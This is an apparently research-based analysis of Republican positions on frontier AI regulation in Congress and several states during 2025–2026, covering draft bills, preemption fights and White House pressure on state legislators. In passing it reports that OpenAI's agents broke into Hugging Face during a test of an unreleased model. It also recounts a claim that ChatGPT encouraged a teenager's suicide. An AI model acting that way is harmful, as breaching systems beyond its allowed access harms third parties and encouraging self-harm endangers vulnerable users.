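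Cruz's vote is a good reason to doubt that the total reflects how many senators opposed the clause. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the clause was almost certainly lost, and its supporters had nothing to gain by going on record against child safety groups and their own state governments. According to the Tribune, only about five Republican senators had publicly opposed or questioned the clause before the deal collapsed. The number who really disliked it was probably between five and 52, and the vote can't narrow that range.

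The vote shows that 52 Republican senators were willing to be seen protecting the states' power to regulate AI, a position Cruz had called support for the "DEI speech police" three days earlier. If Republican voters had already thought of state AI law as a Democratic cause, some senators would presumably have wanted to show those voters a "no" vote. The vote is little evidence of senators' views on catastrophic risk, because the clause also covered deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software, and no state had yet enacted a frontier AI law.

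### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when Steve Scalise and then Trump proposed putting preemption in the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, members often try to add measures that might not pass alone. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it. In early December Scalise said that leaders would look for another place for preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as the second of three attempts in Congress to establish federal primacy over state AI law.

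Because Democrats could block the measure this time, its failure is weaker evidence of Republican dissent than the July vote was. The dissent was still loud, however. Bannon accused technology executives of turning Trump's supporters against him while enriching themselves, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that some MAGA Republicans went on to oppose the executive order Trump signed a few days later.

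Sacks answered these critics on X that December. He sorted their worries into "4 C's": child safety, communities (which meant local control over data centres), creators and censorship. He said that preemption would leave most of these alone, and that the threat of censorship came from blue states. His list left out catastrophic risk, which SB 53 addresses, either because he didn't want to raise it or because conservatives weren't pressing him on it.

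### Why Republicans objected

The main Republican dissenters' public statements suggest the second explanation. A systematic count of speeches might rank their reasons differently, but catastrophic risk was clearly not the usual one in 2025.

States' rights was the most common argument. Johnson thought states should be free to experiment, and Hawley said much the same. A senator can hold this view and still think SB 53 is a bad law, so it reveals little about their views on AI. Child safety was nearly as common an argument, and it was awkward for Cruz, who had just helped pass a federal law against non-consensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones. Blackburn also raised artists' rights. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she did not want Congress to suspend it for the benefit of technology companies.

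Much of the rest, especially from Hawley and Bannon, reflected distrust of those companies. Sacks had admitted on his podcast that Republicans feared looking like Big Tech's helpers. This distrust could be a powerful argument for frontier rules, since a person who distrusts OpenAI or Google has little reason to let them judge their own safety. But most Republicans who used it in 2025 were talking about censorship, children or jobs.

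Catastrophic risk was mostly peripheral to the debate. None of the senators' objections that the Tribune described mentioned it. Greene came close when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. Brendan Steinhauser's group, the Alliance for Secure AI, bought ads on Fox News streaming and Newsmax that reminded conservatives of past warnings about AI "going rogue", including some from Cruz. Steinhauser evidently thought the argument would persuade Republicans but that they needed to be reminded of it. In October 2025, Bannon and prominent AI scientists signed an open statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad agreement that developers could build it safely.

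Hawley went furthest. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would bar developers of the most advanced systems from releasing them without first taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. SB 53, which Newsom signed the same month, has no requirement that strict. So at least one well-known conservative senator proposed tougher catastrophic-risk rules than California's while the White House was attacking California's as too burdensome.

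### National rules modelled on the state laws

In March 2026 Blackburn released a discussion draft that put many of these concerns into one bill, with a name chosen to spell out TRUMP AMERICA AI. The Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* lists protections for children and artists, and audits of high-risk systems for bias, including bias based on political affiliation. It also includes duties that closely resemble SB 53's. Large frontier developers would have to write and follow protocols against catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

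Blackburn's discussion draft would override state laws on managing catastrophic risk, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would replace them with the Energy Department testing programme from Hawley's bill, which bars developers from releasing a model until they have complied. According to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026), state attorneys general would keep their power to enforce child protection measures and to hold developers liable for defective systems. Cruz and Trump had raised "woke AI" and state safety rules together. Blackburn shares their complaint about bias, but her draft deals with political slant and catastrophic risk in separate sections with separate remedies.

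On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first bipartisan House plan, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, backed it, as did Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft's frontier sections "borrow heavily" from California's and New York's laws. Like both laws, they set a $500 million revenue threshold and use the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage to define catastrophe. Their reporting deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours match California's.

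The draft also goes beyond California's law. Large developers would have to hire outside auditors, licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to check every six months whether the developers were following their safety plans. The auditors would also assess whether the plans were good enough, which no official in California does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office puts the maximum fine at $1 million a day. State attorneys general could go to court alongside the U.S. attorney general.

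In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on civil rights, privacy and product liability would remain in force. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, while preempting a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. Trahan uses "federalize" to mean that a national version would replace the state law. Large developers would keep most of the same duties, but California legislators could not add to them. The preemption and the federal transparency and auditing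 rules would all lapse after three years unless Congress acted.

Most of the fierce opposition came from the left. The Democratic House Commission on AI, whose co-chairs include Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the draft because of preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Steinhauser liked the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states.

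Houchin defended this draft in language close to Sacks's. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes her warning against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". She accepted the objection to regulating AI state by state but backed the substance of the state laws. Her support is evidence that Republicans had not come to see catastrophic-risk rules as a Democratic project, since they would then be expected to have led the attack on the draft, but three Republicans are a small, self-selected sample.

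### The FRONTIER Act and the July hack

Obernolte and Trahan then split up their draft because, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package got through the Science Committee in July. The catastrophic-risk provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The same six members introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

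Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Houchin mentioned the incident in the sponsors' statement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), and said that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites". Obernolte said the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", which a White House draft had called purely speculative eight months before.

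The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53, and sets heavier duties for bigger companies. It keeps the safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. Unlike either state law, it would let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if he found that the company's activity posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a company defying the government could face civil or criminal penalties.

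The bill's preemption was narrower than the June draft's. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the central subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the change protected other state laws on AI development more than the frontier laws. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

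Also on 23 July, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Companies would have to be able to slow or shut down any system that cost more than $100 million to train and had earned at least $500 million from outside users in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, while the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

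In October the idea gained a more powerful Republican supporter, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that he opposed a pause in AI development but wanted companies to have a kill switch, saying, "If it goes rogue, you can stop it." Loss of control had seemed a fringe worry among Republicans in the moratorium fight fifteen months earlier, but Guthrie raised it without any state law prompting him.

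On 7 November, Sacks warned that Democrats would make companies seek government approval for every frontier model. Three days later, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a bill that moved toward such a requirement. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, whereas Trump's order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary reviews.

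| Proposal | Republican sponsors | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Blackburn | No release until the developer complies with federal testing rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin at introduction | Commerce secretary could suspend development, release or use |
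| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Moran | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Lawler | National Security Agency review before release |

Most of these powers are stronger than anything in SB 53, which lets a company set its own danger thresholds and release what it likes. But a member can sponsor a bill that leaders will never bring to a vote and still get credit for doing something about a frightening news story. It is not known whether a majority of Republicans would vote for any of these bills.

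### The Senate talks

Thune and Cruz had more influence over what reached a vote, and by September they were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about the most advanced models. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a "duty of care", a legal obligation to aim to prevent catastrophe when designing products. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

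They had not settled how this would work. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported a few days later that the commerce secretary might demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, but Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" meant. Cruz said publicly that he wanted to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". His wording left out loss of control, which Guthrie, Moran and the state laws all cover.

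Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a "hoax" on 14 September and suggested that existing powers were enough. Thune said the same day that Congress had "a job to do". He said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", though he wanted a light touch and complained about people who always imagine the worst case (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). House Speaker Mike Johnson was less enthusiastic, saying Congress "may need to do something" but pointing to existing guardrails and corporate responsibility. Neither Thune nor Johnson repeated the word "hoax" or attacked Trump for using it.

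The same reporters wrote that panic about AI was spreading through Congress "but mostly on the Democratic side", where the House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted companies to slow down. This is probably the clearest party gap of 2026. Democrats were more alarmed and more willing to say so, and some went much further than Republicans did. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed banning superintelligence. The difference in alarm could eventually lead the parties to vote differently, but in September the Senate leaders of both parties were still discussing the same kind of law.

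The talks then stalled. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the two sides disagreed over how far the bill should go. By 29 September, Cruz said that they had no agreement and that a committee could take up the bill only after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump's opposition must have made a deal less attractive, because any Republican who compromised with Klobuchar risked angering him over a bill he might well veto. A Republican could therefore believe the danger was real but hold back out of loyalty or caution.

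### The safety caucus

Sixteen days after the midterms, House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) says the caucus will endorse safety bills and bring in developers and experts to brief members after serious incidents. It lists catastrophic misuse and loss of control among the reasons for founding the caucus. Moran said AI "should not be a partisan issue".

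Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the three co-chairs, the caucus has eight Republicans and 21 Democrats. That is under 4% of House Republicans and about 10% of House Democrats, so Democrats joined at more than twice the rate. The gap may partly reflect recruitment, because a new caucus mostly recruits through its co-chairs' friends, and two of the three co-chairs are Democrats.

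Three of the Republicans, Celeste Maloy, Blake Moore and Mike Kennedy, represent Utah, which has only four House seats. The White House had fought a Republican legislator's frontier bill there in February. The three joined a group dedicated to AI safety nine months later, which suggests that White House pressure hadn't made the subject off limits for Utah Republicans.

### What the Democratic majorities change

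Democrats won the midterms of 3 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new House at no fewer than 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans, and the Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans. Jeffries is due to become speaker in January. Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat. Republican committee chairmen will no longer decide which AI bills get a hearing.

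The balance on preemption shifted on 19 November, the day the caucus launched, when Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably remain in force alongside a federal deadline of 15 days, and Illinois or California could go further still. Lieu says he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill, which would make it a floor.

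Floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal standard, gives Republicans little of what Sacks and Cruz wanted. A company that meets a strict national standard already satisfies most weaker state laws, so removing them spares it little more than some paperwork. Companies complain about the stricter state laws, which would stay. Broadband Breakfast asked the technology industry whether a floor would leave it with the same patchwork of laws as before.

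Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him and that her new version also adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. If he drops out, the most developed catastrophic-risk bill in Congress will lose its lead Republican, mainly because of a dispute over state power. People who judge bills by their sponsors could then take it for a Democratic bill, even though Obernolte helped write most of it.

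Some people outside the Republican Party are also open to preemption. Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of driving state regulation, sent members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Lieu said in December 2025 that he could accept federal rules displacing state ones once Congress had set a reasonable standard. There is room for a bargain in which Democrats get audits and shutdown powers and Republicans get one set of federal rules for at least some subjects.

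Democrats will need such a bargain to pass a law before Trump leaves office. They have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Only eight House Republicans have joined the safety caucus.

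## How Republicans in the states responded

While frontier bills waited for a vote in Congress, some Republican state legislators proposed such laws or voted for one. In the 2026 sessions, Republicans in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska sponsored bills modelled on California's and New York's laws, months after Sacks and Cruz had attacked those states. White House officials contacted legislators about all three bills, and none became law with its frontier provisions intact. In Illinois, which Democrats control, most Republican legislators voted for a frontier law stricter than California's.

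### What Utah's bill would have required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The version that reached the House floor, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), follows SB 53 closely. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, and it would have given large developers the same main duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

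In some respects Fiefia's bill was tougher than California's law. It would have allowed fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, as in New York. Its whistleblower protection would have covered all employees of a frontier developer, not only those who work on risk. Developers would also have had to report a loss of control that hurt nobody if it showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

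The largest addition concerned children. It would have required a large developer to have a separate plan for preventing harms such as self-harm and severe emotional distress if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Fiefia relied heavily on this part to argue for the bill. On the House floor he told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

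A House committee approved the bill unanimously on 27 January, so its Republican members were willing to support most of SB 53's contents in a bill sponsored by a Republican. Fewer might have backed the catastrophic-risk half without the child safety provisions, but the vote can't show how many.

### How the bill died

On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, putting it on hold without voting it down, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, made the motion. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader in the state Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), is one sentence long and says the administration is "categorically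 opposed" to the bill and considers it "unfixable" and contrary to its "AI Agenda".

The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March. On 6 March, as the session ended, the House filed it among the bills not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

The hold came a week before the memo, so the memo can't have caused it. UPR reverses the order, putting the memo a few days before the hold, and PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) says the bill died in the state Senate, which it never reached.

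Earlier pressure might have caused the hold, though. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, cited a source who said White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. Those talks would have started around the start of February, just before the hold. It isn't public whether Snider knew about them. The memo then probably made the bill much harder to revive. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quoted Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group that supported the bill, as saying the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

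The only reason the White House gave in the memo was its own agenda, and it offered no legal argument or amendment. Axios' source said an official had told Fiefia there was nothing he could do to satisfy him. A White House official later told NPR, in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, that the administration had never told a state it couldn't protect children, but did not comment on the memo.

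Utah Republicans said the White House objected to the state's AI bill on national security grounds. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House did not explain its security concerns when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). In Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security".

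That objection doesn't match the bill's text well. Fiefia's bill put duties on companies, not on the federal government. It excluded lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact anything in their published plans that might endanger national security. Schultz could still have thought that only the federal government should deal with AI and weapons, but that is an objection to states acting in this area, not to the bill being left-wing.

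In the coverage of the bill's defeat, no Utah Republican called it a blue-state import or the work of doomers, even though it resembled a California law that Sacks had criticised. But that would have been an awkward charge to make against a Republican colleague's bill that a committee had just passed unanimously, so their silence is only moderate evidence that they didn't see the bill that way.

The blue-state argument came up in Utah as a complaint against the White House. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) recalled that the administration had justified Trump's December order as a defence against "woke" rules in blue states. The writer called it a broken promise that the White House then opposed a Republican bill in a red state. Supporters of the bill also put up billboards attacking Sacks.

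### Fiefia, Cox and the plan to try again

Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected to the White House's involvement. He told a Politico event in February that "regulation should be left to the states", according to KUER. But he was thinking mainly of companies that sell "sexualized chatbots to kids", and he spoke more leniently of companies developing models to compete with China. Utah's Republican leaders made a similar distinction, worrying that rules on AI development would push companies abroad. Fiefia insisted that his bill did not regulate development. His separate bill on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, passed the House in February.

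By September Cox was also asking Congress for guardrails on the development of advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. Gehrke (2026) reports in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Cox wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, both of which were central to HB 286. Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax" that same week, so Cox was openly disagreeing with him about frontier safety. But Cox was asking for federal action, which challenged the White House less than reviving the Utah bill would have.

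Despite his quarrel with the administration, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a primary on 23 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). AI may have been a small part of the race, but a bill copied largely from California evidently didn't make him unacceptable to Republican primary voters in his district.

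On 1 December Fiefia told a conference in Washington that he planned to reintroduce the bill in the next session. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators were considering whether to require outside audits and how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors. If they add audits, the new bill will be stricter than the one the White House called unfixable.

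Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Taken literally, this would make half of his own bill unnecessary once Congress passed a law. But he opposes a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and he doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within 12 months.

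### Florida's refusal

The Florida case is more about deference to Trump than about frontier AI. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots and require companies to tell consumers when they were talking to a machine. His plan also covered data privacy and the use of people's names and likenesses without consent. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* lists Florida among the states where frontier bills stalled. That seems mistaken, since news reports on his plan describe no duties to prevent catastrophes.

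The Florida Senate passed the bill in the first week of March 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said he would not take it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Perez said Trump had made it clear that the federal government should be in charge, according to *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. DeSantis answered that the federal government wasn't acting.

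*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the White House contacted Perez and his staff in February. But a House bill on chatbots and personal data had already been stuck in committee since about mid-January, judging by Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Perez may have followed Trump's December order without being contacted, or he may have agreed with it.

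Either way, the speaker went further than the order required. Trump had said that the federal law he wanted should leave states free to protect children, and child protection was a large part of DeSantis's bill. Nobody had called parental controls a doomer or Californian cause. If a Republican speaker would block even those because Trump wanted Washington in charge, other Republican leaders could have blocked frontier bills for the same reason, without believing that frontier laws are left-wing.

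### Calls to other Republican states

PYMNTS, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the White House lobbied legislators and governors in at least six Republican-controlled states: Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. The Utah memo seems to be the only published document from these contacts. Accounts of what happened in the other states come from legislators and unnamed sources.

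| State | Subject of the Republican bill | White House contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Frontier developers and chatbots | Talks with Fiefia, then a memo | House shelved it |
| Tennessee | Frontier developers and chatbots | Phone call to the sponsor | Sponsor cut it to chatbots |
| Nebraska | Frontier developers | Talks with legislators | Legislators cut it to chatbots |
| Florida | Chatbots, likenesses and consumer data | Contact with the House speaker | House refused to take it up |
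| Missouri | Liability for AI harms, and deepfakes | Call with the sponsor | Sponsor was still rewriting it in April |

Tennessee provides the clearest link between a White House call and a change to a state bill. On 24 March State Senator Ken Yager promoted his bill to one committee with stories of families harmed by chatbots. On 7 April he told another committee that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him assuring his colleagues that the bill no longer covered companies just because they were frontier developers, but "only chatbots". In Nebraska, State Senator Tanya Storer's bill on AI risk management also became a chatbot bill after the White House spoke to legislators there. Storer did not comment, so the reason for that change is less certain.

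Missouri State Senator Joe Nicola sponsored a bill to make the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for the harm it caused, and to ban harmful deepfakes. It wasn't a frontier AI bill, but the White House still objected. Nicola says Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, told him that the bill was too broad, that some penalties were "a bit steep" and that it would limit developers too strictly. These are ordinary complaints about business regulation, and nothing in Nicola's account suggests that Meyer called the bill woke or its supporters doomers.

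Two of Nicola's Republican colleagues had already stalled the bill because they feared losing federal broadband money under Trump's order. Mitchell puts the amount at risk at almost $90 million, while MultiState puts it at $900 million. Nicola pointed out that Texas had passed AI laws without losing any broadband money. By April he was working on the 11th version of his bill, and he said the threat made him "want to push back even harder".

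Louisiana legislators shelved several AI bills that spring, according to Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations*. It isn't clear whether any dealt with frontier models.

Officials mostly let chatbot rules through and had frontier duties taken out. This matches the framework the White House published in March, which opposed state regulation of AI development. A source involved with Tennessee's bill told Mitchell that by intervening in the home states of Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, officials had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" over a federal law.

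### The Illinois vote

Illinois's SB 315 borrows from California's and New York's laws and adds a requirement that large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year. Its chief Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, is a Democrat. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democratic Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

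The published totals aren't broken down by party, but they show the minimum Republican support. Democrats held 78 of the 118 House seats, so even if they all voted yes, at least 32 of the 40 Republicans did too. In the Senate, where Democrats held 40 of 59 seats, at least 12 of the 19 Republicans voted yes. The five votes against may have come from either party.

No Illinois House Republican voted against the bill, seven months after Sacks and Krishnan had accused AI safety advocates of using California to regulate the whole country. Republicans had too few seats to stop the bill, which in one way makes their votes better evidence of whether AI safety law had become partisan. Members of a small minority often vote against the majority's bills simply to register an objection, and these Republicans would have risked little by objecting to a Democratic law copied from California.

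The vote is weaker evidence that Republicans would pass such a law where they are in charge. Illinois Republicans had no Republican governor or speaker to embarrass, and there are no reports that the White House called them. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bill throughout, according to Capitol News Illinois, so a Republican could vote for it without appearing anti-business. Capitol News Illinois had reported earlier, in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, that legislators were following California's and New York's model "at the urging of industry lobbyists".

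### Republicans who defended the states' role

Many Republican officials wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI, though most were thinking of children, fraud or deepfakes. FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that Utah legislators, including House Republican leaders, wrote to their US senators in 2025 to oppose the moratorium. DeSantis objected to Congress blocking state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, told NPR that the prospect of a ten-year ban on enforcement had been "really, genuinely scary". He was more hopeful about the White House's March framework, so he did not oppose all federal standards.

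On 3 March 2026, 50 Republican state legislators sent Trump a letter protesting that officials were pressing states to drop AI bills. They said that state action was "fully consistent with conservative principles", and they defended legislation "aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" as well as child safety measures. The letter is some of the best evidence that Republicans outside Utah supported frontier rules, but its signatories made up only a little over 1% of the roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators.

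Fiefia was also among 203 state legislators from 42 states who signed a June letter opposing the three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act. The letter defended state AI laws of every kind, so a legislator could sign it without caring about frontier models.

Some Republicans kept pursuing narrower bills. In Pennsylvania, State Senator Tracy Pennycuick sponsored a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or violence, and said she was only "mildly interested" in what Washington was doing. Texas State Senator Angela Paxton disliked the idea of a patchwork of state laws but wanted states to keep their power until a strong federal law existed.

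Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote Texas's AI law, came closest among Republicans to treating frontier laws as a Democratic approach. He told Bloomberg Government that red and blue states differed over whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or to ban specific uses that nobody wanted, and he favoured the bans. His argument resembles the White House draft's complaint that SB 53 rested on speculation, but he made it without mocking anyone. He could have reached this view independently of Sacks, since Texas passed its law before Sacks turned his attention to SB 53.

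### Frontier laws compared with other AI laws

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the bills were by Republicans. Her comparison covers all AI bills, so it can't show whether Republicans were giving up on frontier laws.

The Associated Press named six states that had enacted chatbot rules by the summer of 2026. Republicans run three of them (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska), and Democrats run the other three (Colorado, Connecticut and Oregon). But Democrats run all three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois).

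The parties are further apart on frontier laws than on protections for children, as we would expect if frontier laws had become associated with one party. But in Tennessee and Nebraska, Republicans proposed frontier rules and removed them after hearing from the White House, so at least part of the gap reflects intervention in particular bills rather than a lack of Republican interest. No Republican-led state had enacted a frontier law before the attacks began, so none had one to retreat from. This section also covers only Republican bills that drew press coverage, and others may have failed unnoticed.

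### Deference, agreement or industry pressure

Republicans might have dropped these bills because they deferred to Trump, because they had come to see frontier laws as left-wing, or because technology companies lobbied them. The evidence best supports deference. Yager said he had changed his bill because the White House asked, and Perez cited Trump's wishes. Missouri Republicans also deferred in a sense, but because they feared losing broadband money, not out of loyalty. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Bloomberg Government that Republicans kept proposing AI rules but that people at a "choke point", such as a governor or speaker, "get cowed and intimidated". Carson campaigns for such rules, but his description fits Utah and Florida, where the sponsors persisted and legislative leaders stopped them.

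There is much less evidence that Republicans had come to see frontier laws as left-wing. A few months after the speeches of 2025, Republican sponsors copied California's law, and a Utah committee backed the result unanimously. Neither would have happened if the speeches had persuaded state Republicans, and the White House would have had little need to call sponsors privately. Some Republicans may have held the view without saying so, and Capriglione's doubts about theoretical risks are close to it.

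It is hard to tell whether state Republicans were responding to industry pressure or deferring to Trump, because companies could work through the White House. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. If one of them complained to the White House and an official then called a state senator, the senator would appear to be deferring to Trump. Coverage of Utah's HB 286 doesn't identify any company that lobbied against it. KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026) reports that two AI super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend without limit, put $1.3 million into Utah primaries in 2026. But those were congressional primaries, and the report came out three months after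 HB 286 had failed.

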